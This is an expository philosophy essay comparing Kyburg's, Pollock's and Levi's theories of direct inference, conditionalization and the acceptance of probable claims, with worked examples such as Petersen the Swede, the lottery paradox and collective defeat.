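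The new test is strict. Suppose the inspector had looked at one ball in the urn, knowing it was not b, and found it white. She could then rule out 100 red balls in this urn but not in an anonymous set, so she could no longer apply the general figure of 0.51 to the urn. If the only replacement were the interval from 0 to 0.99, Thorn's solution would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve.

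He can avoid this problem because he also changes the kind of statistic that direct inference starts from. Following Bacchus, he uses expected frequencies, which are averages of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. Ball b is one of the 99 balls the inspector has not examined, and she knows nothing special about them, so she can apply 0.51 to that smaller class and keep her original probability. She can't do this in the original case with 49 white balls, because she knows that the other 51 are not white. She would need the share of red balls among ACME balls that are not white. If that share were, say, 85 percent, she should expect about 43 red balls in the urn and put the probability for b at about 0.43.

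This looks like an improvement on both Kyburg and Pollock. But it requires a person to consider what she would be justified in believing about a hypothetical anonymous set, which is much harder than checking whether one interval contains another. It also does not resolve Bernard's case. Thorn believes that one can sometimes draw a reasonable conclusion from two overlapping classes, but his revised principles do not supply it, and he is content to follow Reichenbach's advice to suspend judgment.

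### Tosses and awakenings

Competing statistics sometimes concern different kinds of things. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of that awakening and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Half of all tosses of a fair coin land heads, which suggests 1/2. But if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads, which suggests 1/3. Pollock and his students, writing as the OSCAR Seminar, argued for 1/3 by direct inference in 2008. Joel Pust replied in 2011 that the inference to 1/2 is equally good, so each defeats the other. Pollock's rule of subproperty defeat, as stated in *Probable Probabilities*, doesn't decide between them, because it compares descriptions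 of the same number of things, and here one statistic concerns tosses while the other concerns pairs of a toss and a day. Thorn set such cases aside in his own principles and answered Pust separately, arguing that the logically stronger description should prevail however many things it relates. Kyburg's Bayesian principle also seems to favor 1/3. Half of all pairs of a toss and a day, Monday or Tuesday, involve heads, but in the subset of pairs where the woman is awake, only a third do. Someone who prefers 1/2 can still object that she was certain to wake at least once, so finding herself awake gives her no evidence about the coin. Pollock's rules yield an answer here only with a further principle for comparing tosses with pairs, and Pust and Thorn disagree about that principle.

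## Levi and Seidenfeld on direct inference and conditionalization

Isaac Levi was a graduate student at Columbia University alongside Kyburg and later taught there. He thought Kyburg's rules fail when they select a broad class over a narrower one because the broad class has the more precise statistic. The two men argued about this for decades, usually using the example of a Swede called Petersen. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician who wrote his thesis under Levi, made a related criticism of how Kyburg's theory handles samples.

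### When a chance applies to a case

Levi's direct inferences start from chances, which he took to be dispositions of physical set-ups. Seidenfeld gives the simplest case in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. A coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads when someone flips it by a certain method. If a person knows this, knows that someone is flipping the coin by that method, and has no other relevant evidence, then her degree of belief in heads must be 1/2.

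In practice she always knows something else, for instance that the coin is old or that the flip takes place indoors. On Levi's view, she may still use the chance of 1/2 only if she knows that these further facts are irrelevant to it. Otherwise she needs the chance of heads when someone flips an old coin indoors by this method, and she may have no idea what that is. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi states the requirement in terms of classes, saying that an inquirer should always base a direct inference on the narrowest class to which she knows the case belongs. Reichenbach had said nearly the same, but he meant the narrowest class with reliable statistics, a qualification that Levi drops.

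If an agent knows little about the narrowest reference class, Levi lets her probability be indeterminate. He then represents her state of mind by a set of probability functions, all of which she regards as permissible. Seidenfeld stresses that this differs from having an exact probability she hasn't yet worked out, which would still commit her to acting on a single number.

Levi had a general reason for wanting states without exact probabilities. Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9, a colleague she respects gives it 0.2, and she wants to look at the question afresh. If she moves straight from 0.9 to another exact number, she begs the question by taking a side. To avoid this, she has to retreat to a state that rules out neither figure. Strict Bayesians can't allow such a state because they require an exact probability for everything.

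### Petersen the Swede

An agent knows that 90 percent of Swedes are Protestants and that Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. She also knows that 85, 91 or 95 percent of Swedes in Malmö are Protestants, but not which figure is correct. To give Levi the chances he needs, suppose that someone picked Petersen at random. What is the probability that he is a Protestant?

The agent doesn't know that living in Malmö is irrelevant, so on Levi's view she isn't allowed to use the national figure of 90 percent. If she has no view about which of the three local figures is correct, her probability is indeterminate between 0.85 and 0.95. On Kyburg's view her probability is exactly 0.90. The range for Malmö contains the national figure and is merely less precise, so under his strength rule she ignores the range.

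The two answers can lead to different decisions. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if Petersen is a Protestant. At 80 cents, both philosophers would tell the agent to buy it. At 92 cents, Kyburg would tell her to refuse it, because the probability he assigns is 0.90. Levi would permit her to buy or refuse, because he permits any option that is best according to at least one of her probabilities.

Kyburg's answer is not obviously wrong on its own, but Levi objects that it doesn't fit with the answers Kyburg gives when the agent knows more. Seidenfeld lists six of those answers.

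| What the agent knows about the share of Protestants in Malmö | Kyburg's probability for Petersen |
|---|---|
| It is 85 percent | 0.85 |
| It is 91 percent | 0.91 |
| It is 95 percent | 0.95 |
| It is 85 or 95 percent | 0.90 |
| It is 85 or 91 percent | 0.90 |
| It is 85, 91 or 95 percent | 0.90 |

Suppose a Bayesian tries to match this table by giving each of the three local figures a prior probability. If she learns that the figure is 85 or 95, her probability for Petersen will be a weighted average of 0.85 and 0.95, which equals 0.90 only if she considers the two figures equally likely. If she learns instead that the figure is 85 or 91, the weighted average of 0.85 and 0.91 equals 0.90 only if she considers 91 five times as likely as 85. The prior probabilities of 85, 91 and 95 must therefore be 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7. But then her probability for Petersen before she learns anything more is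 (0.85 + 5 × 0.91 + 0.95)/7, or about 0.907, and the last row of the table requires 0.90, so no choice of priors matches the whole table.

Levi calls the principle that Kyburg violates here confirmational conditionalization. Everyone has a standard that settles which probabilities would be appropriate to each body of beliefs she might hold, and Levi calls this standard her confirmational commitment. Under the principle, if one body of beliefs consists of another plus a proposition e, the probabilities for the larger body must be those for the smaller one conditional on e. Because this constrains a single standard and people may change their standards, only someone who keeps the same standard while she learns has to update in the ordinary Bayesian way. Kyburg can't explain the mismatch as a change of standard, because his theory has one fixed standard for everyone.

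The argument for the principle uses bets that are called off under certain conditions. Suppose an agent is offered a bet that Petersen is a Protestant, with all stakes returned if the Malmö figure turns out to be 91 percent. In that case she gets the same whether or not she bets, so the possibility shouldn't affect her decision. If she then rules out 91 percent and her standards stay the same, the bet should be as attractive as before, but an agent who follows Kyburg's table may change her mind about it.

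Another of Levi's examples makes the strength rule look worse than a gap of 0.007 does. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from urn A if it lands heads or from urn B if it lands tails. Urn A holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones. Urn B holds one white ball and either 90 red and 9 blue or 80 red and 19 blue. Jones knows that the coin landed tails, so the ball came from urn B, where the share of red balls is between 0.8 and 0.9. For the whole procedure of tossing and drawing, the share of red is between 0.85 and 0.9. The second interval is shorter and lies inside the first, so Jones must use it under Kyburg's rule. He therefore excludes every value below 0.85 because of the contents of urn A, even though he knows the ball didn't come from that urn.

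For white, the exact shares of 0.01 in urn B and 0.005 overall conflict, so Jones uses 0.01, the share in the narrower class. He is now using different reference classes for different colors of the same ball. His interval for blue, again from the whole procedure, runs from 0.095 to 0.145. (Levi prints 0.195 as the upper end, but his own figures give 0.145.) Yet if red has probability 0.9, which Jones allows, and white has 0.01, then blue must have 0.09, which is below that interval.

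### From the sample to the population

Inverse inference goes from an observed sample to an unknown population, the reverse of direct inference, and a Bayesian needs a prior probability to perform it. The statistician Ronald Fisher hoped to avoid the prior by reducing inverse inference to direct inference, and Kyburg's theory supports his method. Seidenfeld argued in a 1978 article, "Direct Inference and Inverse Inference", that this reduction is impossible.

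A laboratory scale illustrates Fisher's method. Its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one gram, so about 95 percent of them are smaller than two grams. Before weighing an object, a chemist can infer directly that the reading will fall within two grams of the true weight with probability 0.95. The scale then reads 50 grams. If that probability still holds after the reading, the object weighs between 48 and 52 grams with probability 0.95, and the chemist has learned this without any prior opinion about its weight.

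The weak step is the word "still", because it assumes that the reading of 50 is irrelevant to the size of the error, and the known behavior of the scale doesn't justify that assumption. If the chemist knew that objects of this kind nearly always weigh about 45 grams, a reading of 50 would suggest an unusually large error. She doesn't know this in the original case, but Levi's condition requires her to know that the reading is irrelevant, not merely to lack evidence that it is relevant.

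Levi gives a version with urns that lets us calculate what the assumption of irrelevance amounts to. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Smith draws a ball from one of them without knowing which urn it is or how it was chosen. A draw "wins" if it yields a black ball from C or a white ball from D, so the chance of winning is 0.9 whichever urn he draws from. Smith's ball is black, so he has won if and only if the urn is C. Among draws that yield a black ball, the share of winners could be anything from 0 to 1, so under Kyburg's rules the figure of 0.9 for all draws still applies. Smith's probability that the urn is C therefore changes from the interval [0, 1] to 0.9.

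A Bayesian would use Bayes's theorem, by which the black ball raises the probability of urn C to 0.9 if its prior probability was 1/2. With a prior of 1/10 the result is 0.5, and with 1/100 it is about 0.08. Treating the color as irrelevant to winning is therefore correct only for someone who already thought the two urns equally likely, and Smith had no such opinion. Levi says that Kyburg and Fisher promise "something for nothing".

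Kyburg replied to this kind of criticism in his 1980 article "Conditionalization". He rejected conditionalization as a general requirement on rational belief, so a proof that his probabilities violate it was no refutation. He later criticized Bayesians in turn, arguing in *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* that Bayesian inverse inference can conflict with direct inference and that direct inference is the one to keep. In the urn example, nine draws in ten win, whichever urn Smith has. But a Bayesian who gave urn C a prior probability of 1/100 and then sees a black ball must think it about 92 percent likely that this draw lost. Kyburg would say that she has let an arbitrary prior override a known frequency. She would answer that the 90 percent describes all draws, whereas she knows that hers yielded a black ball and has not been told what proportion of such draws win.

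Levi didn't claim that the violation refutes Kyburg. He remarked that someone who already denies that a rational person must believe the logical consequences of her beliefs is unlikely to be troubled by it. Commentators have also doubted that it settles the dispute. Spielman, in *Seidenfeld's critique of Kyburgian statistics*, defends Kyburg outright, and a dissertation, *Levi and the Defense of Bayesianism*, calls Levi's appeal to conditionalization premature. *Kyburg, Levi, and Petersen* criticizes both men and argues that Petersen's case exposes a defect in what Levi says about degrees of belief that do not come from direct inference. It seems fair to press him on this, since he has to say where an agent's opinions about the three Malmö figures should come from.

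### Whether the objection reaches Pollock

Levi aimed all this at Kyburg. His 2002 paper does not mention Pollock, and neither does Seidenfeld's account of the dispute. Pollock knew of the dispute, since the references in his 1983 article include two of Levi's papers, Seidenfeld's 1978 paper and Kyburg's reply. Whether the objection also works against Pollock depends on what his rules imply in cases like Petersen's.

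Pollock's singular probabilities are proportions of possible worlds, so at any one time they obey the probability calculus by definition. But the agent has to estimate them, and her estimates might change over time in ways that conditionalizing a prior could not produce.

Petersen's case, as Levi set it up, does not show that they do. If we read the percentages as generic probabilities, the agent knows that the Malmö figure is 85, 91 or 95, so she knows that it isn't 90. On the natural reading of subproperty defeat, this undercuts the inference from the national figure and leaves her with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. Here Pollock agrees with Levi against Kyburg.

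If we replace the 91 with 90, the possible figures for Malmö are 85, 90 and 95 percent. Nothing Pollock's agent knows now contradicts the default that Malmö resembles the rest of Sweden, so she uses 0.90. She still uses it if she learns that the figure is 85 or 90, or that it is 90 or 95. A Bayesian can match the first of these answers only by giving 85 a prior probability of zero, and the second only by giving 95 a prior probability of zero. To match both, the Bayesian must put all the prior probability on 90. If the figure then turns out to be 85, the usual formula requires dividing zero by zero, whereas Pollock's agent moves to 0.85. So no ordinary prior reproduces the way his agent's estimates change. Oddly, replacing 91 with 90 also turns an indefinite answer into an exact one.

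Levi, however, could not call this incoherent. He takes conditional probabilities as basic and defines them even for propositions with probability zero, provided that they are consistent with what the agent believes. One can then have a prior that puts everything on 90 and still gives Petersen a probability of 0.85 if the Malmö figure is 85, and it fits all of Pollock's answers. What Levi could object to is how opinionated it is. It treats 85 and 95 as real possibilities and gives them no probability whatever, on the strength of no information about Malmö. (Some Bayesians go further and say that such defaults simply are a prior.)

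With the urns, Pollock could reply that "black from C or white from D" is an artificial disjunction and so not projectible, as he did with "bird or sea tortoise". The scale example is harder for him to dismiss, because the size of a measurement error is an ordinary physical quantity. If it is projectible, his default carries the 0.95 over to the case where the scale reads 50.

An agent violates conditionalization more plainly when new evidence defeats something she already believes, as the black swan did for the naturalist. Suppose, in an invented case, that two clerks, Ann and Ben, keep a register of driving records, and that each made half of the entries listing a driver's record as clean. Ann's entries are always right, and Ben's are right 40 percent of the time. Drivers with clean records have an accident probability of 0.05 and other drivers 0.10, whoever made the entry. The register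 lists Tom's record as clean. Seventy percent of such entries are right, so Pollock's agent has a reason to believe that Tom's record is clean. If she believes it, she puts the probability that he has an accident at 0.05.

If she then learns that Ann made the entry, the figure stays at 0.05. If she learns that it was Ben, she loses her reason for the belief, and the figure becomes 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.08. A Bayesian's present probability must be an average of the values she might move to, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The weighted average of 0.05 and 0.08 is 0.05 only if she gives Ben no chance of having made the entry, yet half of the entries are his. A Bayesian would have started at 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.065, which is halfway between 0.05 and 0.08.

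The agent's own conditional probabilities don't predict the change either. While she believes that Tom's record is clean, it is clean in every world she counts, including those where Ben made the entry. Her probability for an accident given that it was Ben is therefore 0.05 until the moment she learns that it was. (If she had also come to believe that Ann made the entry, there would be no such worlds, and this conditional probability would be undefined.)

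A strict Bayesian will regard this as a serious fault. Levi had less reason to, because he also gave full beliefs a probability of 1 and allowed people to abandon them later. Confirmational conditionalization also compares bodies of belief where one enlarges the other, but the agent who discovers that it was Ben gives up one belief as she adds another. If we start from her beliefs before she formed any view about Tom's record, conditionalizing on "clean" gives 0.05 and conditionalizing on "Ben made the entry" gives 0.08, and both answers agree with hers. Levi instead disputed whether a high probability is a good enough reason to acquire the belief.

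### Conditionalizing on part of the evidence

Thorn's *Defeasible Conditionalization* tries to keep what is right in both approaches. Since an agent rarely has a prior probability for a claim given *everything* she has learned, Thorn allows her to conditionalize on part of her evidence. If she has learned a proposition, and her prior probability for a claim given that proposition is r, she has a defeasible reason to make r her new probability for the claim.

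The main defeater is a prior that takes account of more of the evidence and disagrees. To illustrate with Thorn's figures, suppose that an illness has a prior probability of 0.1 given a cough and 0.9 given a cough and a fever. If a patient has both symptoms, the prior of 0.9 defeats the inference to 0.1 because it uses more of what the doctor knows. Suppose instead that the doctor has a prior of 0.1 given a cough, one of 0.9 given a fever, and none given both. Neither prior then uses strictly more evidence, so Thorn's specificity rule does not decide the case, which has the same form as that of the man with tuberculosis. Thorn adds further rules for inconsistent sets of conclusions.

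An agent with a complete set of priors gets exactly the standard Bayesian answers from this system. An agent with only a few priors can still reach a conclusion, as Pollock wanted. The agent always reasons from her initial priors and total evidence, never from her most recently updated probabilities. Thorn notes that these two procedures, which are equivalent for a Bayesian, are generally not equivalent for defeasible conditionalization.

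The system does not remove Levi's objection, though. Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.90 that a Swede is a Protestant and the obvious priors for each Malmö figure. If she knows only that the figure is 85, 91 or 95, her priors confine the probability given all her evidence to between 0.85 and 0.95. That range contains 0.90, so the specificity rule allows her to keep 0.90. The same reasoning reproduces every row of Kyburg's table, but no complete prior fits that table. Thorn's partial answer is that an agent who adopts 0.90 in this way may not conclude that 0.90 was her prior probability given all the evidence. He calls that inference unnecessary and "potentially suspect". Petersen's case gives a good reason for the restriction, because an agent who drew that conclusion in each row would have inconsistent priors. But Levi would still ask what justifies adopting 0.90.

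### What ignorance about Malmö permits

Suppose finally that the agent knows the national figure but nothing about the share of Protestants in Malmö. Pollock's default gives a probability of 0.90 that Petersen is a Protestant until the agent learns otherwise. On Levi's view she isn't entitled to any definite probability, since she doesn't know that living in Malmö is irrelevant.

In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, Kyburg (1983) objects that Levi's principle gives trivial results when applied generally. Petersen lives on a particular street, has a particular job and owns a particular coat, and nobody has counted the Protestants among Swedes who share all these features. If each unexamined feature blocks the broader statistic, direct inference will nearly always end in an interval like [0, 1]. If only some do, Kyburg asks how anyone is to know when a direct inference is safe.

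Under Levi's theory, the agent can still use 0.90 if she adopts a standard on which living in Malmö makes no difference. But adopting that standard is her own judgment, not the result of a rule of direct inference, and she has to defend it within her particular inquiry. Levi admitted that appeals to context can be a refuge for scoundrels and that he owed a fuller account of how to make them responsibly. In practice, then, Pollock and Levi may often arrive at the same number, but Pollock requires evidence from whoever says that Malmö is different, whereas Levi requires it from whoever says that it isn't.

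Pollock's allocation seems better for everyday use, because on Levi's an agent would have to decide whether Petersen's coat is relevant before she could say anything about his religion. There is also a statistical argument for it. The figures for all Swedish towns and villages, weighted by population, average 90 percent, so someone who used 0.90 for Swedes picked at random would be right on average, even though she would be wrong about many individual towns. That argument no longer holds when somebody who knows the local figures chooses the cases. A bookmaker who sold her tickets at 88 cents, but only on residents of towns where fewer than 85 percent are Protestants, would make money for as long as she kept her default. Levi's rule gives her some protection, since with an interval of [0, 1] she may refuse every ticket, but it also permits her to buy them all.

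## Objections to accepting what is highly probable

People who agree on the probability of a single case may still disagree about what to believe. Under Pollock's statistical syllogism, a high enough probability justifies belief. Kyburg and Levi had different rules for forming beliefs, and the three rules give different results in a lottery.

Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox concerns a fair lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If a high probability is ever enough for belief, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though we know that one will win.

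Raising the threshold for belief does not solve the problem, because every threshold below 1 fails in a large enough lottery. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, observes that with n possible outcomes the threshold must be above (n − 1)/n to prevent such contradictions. A threshold of 0.99 therefore works in a lottery with fifty tickets but not in one with a hundred.

Kyburg kept the threshold and denied that someone who accepts two claims must accept their conjunction. We may then believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that some ticket will win, because none of these beliefs alone contradicts what we know. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, objects that a person with such beliefs is certain to be wrong about something, and that it is hard to see how anyone could rationally enter that state on purpose. Pollock objects that deduction would lose any significant role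 in reaching warranted beliefs. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0.95 accepts that a patient has a bacterial infection and that he is allergic to penicillin, each with probability 0.96. If the two are independent, the probability of both is about 0.92, so she may not accept the conjunction or draw conclusions that need both premises. Kyburg could fairly answer that those conclusions are riskier than either premise. Anyone who lets her conjoin accepted claims freely has to explain why the added risk doesn't matter.

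Luc Bovens and James Hawthorne proposed a milder version, in which "belief" is only a label for claims that a person considers sufficiently probable, and she never treats them as settled. Olsson questions the point of the label, since the person would not use it in her inquiries or decisions.

Pollock kept the conjunction principle and let the reasons defeat one another. The statistical syllogism gives a strong reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose. It gives equally strong reasons to believe that each of the other 999,999 tickets will lose, and if they all do, ticket 1 must win. This argument that ticket 1 will win is as good as the argument that it will lose, so the two cancel. The same happens with every ticket, which Pollock calls collective defeat. The agent therefore does not believe that any particular ticket will lose, though she can still assign each a 0.999999 probability of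 losing.

Levi gave up the threshold.

### Acceptance as a gamble

Levi's 1967 book *Gambling with Truth* treats acceptance as a decision. An inquirer asks a question, lists the possible answers and decides which to rule out. Ruling out more answers gives her more information but raises the chance that she rules out the true one. She would never rule out anything if she cared only about avoiding error, and if she cared only about information, she would do best to believe a contradiction, which rules out everything.

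To balance truth and information, Levi divides one unit of information among the basic answers. In the 1967 book, each of k answers gets an equal share, 1/k, and the inquirer gains an answer's share by ruling it out. Her boldness, q, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much information counts compared with truth. At a boldness of 0.5, a full unit of information counts half as much as being right. Because q cannot exceed 1, she never prefers a false answer to a true one, however informative the false one is.

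If an answer has probability Q and share M, rejecting it adds qM to the expected value of her belief and subtracts Q, because the answer may be true. Under Levi's rule, she therefore rejects the answer if and only if Q is less than qM. She then believes that one of the remaining answers is true.

In an invented case, a car won't start. A mechanic assigns a probability of 0.9 to a flat battery, 0.06 to a faulty starter and 0.04 to a faulty fuel pump, and her boldness is 0.5. Each answer has a share of 1/3, so she rejects any answer whose probability is below 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17. This rules out the starter and the pump, so she believes the battery is flat. The table compares this belief with two more cautious ones. Each belief's value is the probability that it is true minus half the total share of the answers it leaves open.

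| What the mechanic believes | Probability that it is true | Share left open | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is flat | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.73 |
| It is the battery or the starter | 0.96 | 2/3 | 0.63 |
| It is the battery, the starter or the pump | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

With a boldness of 0.15, her cutoff would be 0.05, and she would reject only the pump. But Levi allows her to apply the rule again to the two remaining answers. Once she is certain that the pump is fine, the starter's probability is 0.06/0.96, or 0.0625. Each answer now has a share of 1/2, so the cutoff is 0.075 and she rejects the starter too.

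As Seidenfeld points out, a high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance under this rule. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. An inquirer with a boldness of 1 has a cutoff of 1/3, so she rejects the second and third answers and believes the first, even though it is probably false. Less bold inquirers are more limited in what they can accept in a single step. The answers they reject have a total probability below q, so what they believe has a probability above 1 − q.

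The lottery shows why a high probability is not sufficient for acceptance. The inquirer rejects an answer only if its probability is less than her boldness, q, times its share. If she asks "Which ticket will win?", there are a million answers, each with a probability of one in a million and a share of one in a million. Since q is at most 1, she rejects nothing and suspends judgment. If she asks "Will ticket 1 win?", there are two answers, each with a share of 1/2. At a boldness of 0.5, the probability that ticket 1 will win is far below the cutoff of 0.25, so she believes that it will lose.

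Levi also derives from the rule a degree of belief that depends on how bold someone must be to accept a claim, and that is not a probability. The mechanic would accept in one step that the battery is flat at any boldness above 0.18, so her degree of belief is 1 − 0.18, or 0.82. For the claim that ticket 1 will lose, the degree is 0 when the question is which ticket will win and 0.999998 when the question is whether ticket 1 will win, although the claim's probability is 0.999999 in both cases.

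### Two questions about one ticket

It seems odd that the question a person asks should determine whether she may believe that ticket 1 will lose, when her evidence is the same. Olsson considers this harmless, because people always inquire in response to some question and have no use for acceptance without one. But he adds that nobody may accept answers to different questions at the same time. Otherwise someone could ask about each of the million tickets separately, accept all the answers at once and contradict herself.

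A person can still consider the tickets in a single-winner lottery one at a time. Suppose she accepts a claim when its probability is at least 0.99. Each time she accepts that a ticket will lose, every remaining ticket becomes more likely to win. When 99 are left, the probability that the next one will lose is 98/99, just under 0.99, so she has to stop. Olsson uses this example to show that the person's beliefs stay consistent.

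They are consistent but hardly sensible. She is now certain that one of the last 99 tickets will win, although the probability of this was about one in ten thousand when she started and she has learned nothing about the draw since. Under Levi's own rule she can go further. With a boldness of 0.5, she rules out the next ticket whenever its probability of winning is below 0.25, so she continues until only four tickets remain. If she had started from the other end, she would have been just as certain that one of four different tickets would win. Levi could reply that someone who plans this sequence is really asking which ticket will win, and that the plan fails his rule as an answer to that question because its value would be 0.000002, against 0.5 for suspending judgment. But an inquirer who takes each question as it comes breaks neither Levi's rule nor Olsson's restriction.

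The choice of question matters less in the later version of the theory, because Levi lets the shares differ to reflect whatever makes an answer valuable to the inquirer, such as simplicity or explanatory power. Someone who owns ticket 1 might ask which ticket will win and give "ticket 1" a share of 1/2, because she most wants to know about her own ticket. At a boldness of 0.5, she will then rule out ticket 1 and keep all the others. Her belief therefore depends on how she values information, however she words the question. A person's interests can reasonably determine what she tries to find out, but it is more doubtful that they should also determine what she may be certain of, because she will use that certainty for other purposes too.

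### From acceptance to certainty

On Levi's theory, accepting a claim means becoming certain of it. When the mechanic accepts that the battery is flat, she raises the probability of that claim from 0.9 to 1 and stops treating a faulty starter as a serious possibility. She then treats the claim as settled in all her reasoning and decisions until she has good reason to change her mind.

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) gives an argument against Kyburg and others that also causes difficulties for this view. Suppose a lottery ticket costs a dollar and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion dollars. Its expected payoff is a thousand dollars, so a rational person should buy it. But someone justified in believing that the ticket would definitely lose, and not just that it was unlikely to win, should refuse it whatever the payoff. Pollock concludes that nobody can be justified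 in believing this about a ticket in a fair lottery.

Levi's inquirer believes that ticket 1 will lose when she asks only whether it will win. She could avoid this belief by keeping her boldness at or below 0.000002. However, as Seidenfeld explains, Levi thought that cognitive values govern acceptance, and he kept these separate from economic values. The jackpot therefore shouldn't affect her boldness, even though the resulting belief determines whether she buys the ticket.

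Olsson raises a related problem. Levi equates knowledge with true belief, so if ticket 1 does lose, his theory implies that the inquirer knew it would, which sounds wrong. Olsson would reserve "knowledge" for beliefs whose grounds any reasonable person in the inquirer's position would recognize. This change avoids implying that the inquirer knew, but the inquirer still refuses the billion-dollar ticket.

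The ticket argument is also a problem for Pollock's own theory. Tom, the young Maryland driver, has an accident probability of 0.07, which gives the agent a strong reason to believe that he will have no accident this year. If nothing defeats this reason, the belief becomes part of K, the conjunction of her warranted beliefs. Tom then has no accident in any world where K is true, so by Pollock's definition the singular probability of an accident is 0. The same statistic therefore supports a probability of 0.07 through direct inference and a probability of 0 through the belief.

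Suppose an accident would cost $20,000. Insurance that covers it is worth about $1,400 if the probability of an accident is 0.07, and nothing if the probability is 0. An agent who believed that Tom would have no accident should therefore advise him to refuse the insurance at any price. This is the same mistake as refusing the billion-dollar ticket. Since the syllogism applies to any probability above 0.5, it could raise a claim's probability from 0.6 to 1 in the same way.

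Collective defeat prevents the jump only in some cases. If the agent knows that exactly seven of the hundred drivers in Tom's club will have accidents this year, her beliefs that each driver will have none can't all be true. They defeat one another, and the probability that Tom will have an accident stays at 0.07. If she knows only the general rate, all hundred beliefs could be true, so her belief about Tom is undefeated, even though her evidence about him is no better than in the first case.

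Kyburg's theory avoids the problem because a claim accepted for its high probability is not added to the evidence that determines the probabilities. Pollock could similarly restrict K to beliefs with especially strong reasons. The agent could then believe that Tom will have no accident and still assign a probability of 0.07 to his having one. But she would have to ignore this belief when she considers insurance, and by Pollock's own ticket argument she would not be justified in holding it.

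### Splitting a probable claim

Collective defeat may also take away beliefs that look reasonable. Situations like a lottery are common, as shown by an example from the computer scientist David Poole, which *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund 1997) repeats. We know only that Tweety is a bird. Every kind of bird is exceptional in some respect. Emus and penguins don't fly, for instance, and hummingbirds are unusually small. For each kind, we therefore have a reason to think that Tweety does not belong to it, though Tweety must belong to one of them. Pollock's rules leave us with no belief about which kind Tweety is, which seems correct, but we would still like to believe that Tweety can fly.

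Korb (1992), in *The Collapse of Collective Defeat*, argued that one can turn almost any inductive inference into a lottery, so that collective defeat would block even the most ordinary conclusions. Doerpmund sets out the argument in symbols, and a bag of 100 numbered balls can illustrate it. Balls 1 to 90 are red and 91 to 100 are white. If someone draws one ball at random, it has a 0.9 probability of being red, so the statistical syllogism supports believing that it is red. Each ball also has a 0.99 probability of having stayed in the bag.

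The hundred claims that a particular ball stayed in the bag can't all be true, so they defeat one another. Ball 95 is white, so if we were warranted in believing that the ball taken out was red, we could deduce that ball 95 stayed in. Since collective defeat doesn't allow us to believe this, Korb concludes that we can't be warranted in believing that the ball taken out was red.

Doerpmund replies that collective defeat applies only to a minimal inconsistent set, one that becomes consistent if we drop any of its members. If we are warranted in believing that the ball was red, that belief is already inconsistent with the ninety claims that each red ball stayed in the bag. The ten claims about white balls are not needed for the contradiction, so the set of a hundred isn't minimal. Only the claims about red balls fail, and we can deduce that every white ball stayed in. If we are not warranted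 in believing that the ball was red, he thinks we don't need Korb's argument against that belief.

The reply shows that someone could believe the ball was red without violating the principle of collective defeat, but not that Pollock's rules would lead her to believe it. The set of a hundred fails to be minimal only if we count "the ball was red" as something we are already warranted in believing, which is the point in dispute. Both sides accept that exactly one ball left the bag. Relative to that fact, the set is minimal, because any ninety-nine of the claims could be true together.

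There is also a direct argument that the ball is not red. If balls 1 to 90 all stayed in the bag, the ball taken out must be white. Each of these ninety premises, one for each ball, has a probability of 0.99, and Pollock rates a conclusion as highly as its weakest premise. The argument for white therefore starts out stronger than the argument for red, which rests on a probability of 0.9.

The ninety premises are collectively defeated, but the argument may still have an effect. Pollock distinguishes outright defeat, after which an argument has no further effect, from provisional defeat, after which it can't support a belief but can still block one. Suppose Smith reports that it is raining, Jones that a match is going on in bright sunshine, and Brown that there is no match, and that all three are equally reliable. If Smith's report defeated Jones's outright, nothing would stop us from believing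 Brown. But Jones contradicts both Smith and Brown, so there is no reason to believe one and not the other. Pollock's solution is that Jones's report is only provisionally defeated and still blocks belief in the other two.

Collective defeat is provisional in this sense. On this account, the argument for white still blocks the belief that the ball was red, and Korb is right about the bag, though not for the reason Doerpmund considers. Pollock revised the account in the same paper because he thought it was inadequate for some other cases. A defender of the revised version would need to explain why the argument for red survives when the argument for white, which has stronger premises, does not.

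Pollock has a better reply to the charge that every probable claim splits like this. A newspaper report has no natural division into a hundred equally likely parts. Someone could create one by spinning a numbered wheel and dividing "the report is true" into "the report is true and the wheel stopped at 1", "the report is true and the wheel stopped at 2" and so on. The statistical syllogism would then have to support claims such as "the report is false or the wheel did not stop at 1". Pollock does not generally count such disjunctions as projectible, so he can deny that the syllogism applies. This reply doesn't help with the bag, because "ball 17 stayed in the bag" is no more artificial than "ticket 17 will lose", to which Pollock does apply the syllogism.

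### Believing that every ticket loses

Doerpmund argues that Pollock's rules also support beliefs they should reject. He starts from Pollock's distinction between the lottery paradox and the paradox of the preface. An author has good reason to believe each claim in her book, but she knows that a book of its length very probably contains a mistake. If collective defeat applied to the book as it does to the lottery, she could believe none of its claims.

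Pollock compares the author's situation to the gambler's fallacy. The probability that six tosses of a fair coin include at least one tail is 63/64. Once the first five have landed heads, the probability is only 1/2, and the gambler can no longer use the earlier figure to predict a tail. Suppose the book contains 1,000 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.999. The probability of at least one mistake is about 0.63, but given that 999 of the claims are true, it drops to 0.001. By subproperty defeat, this lower figure undercuts the author's reason to think there is a mistake, so she may go on believing every claim. But she then also believes that the whole book is free of mistakes, and the probability of that is only about 0.37.

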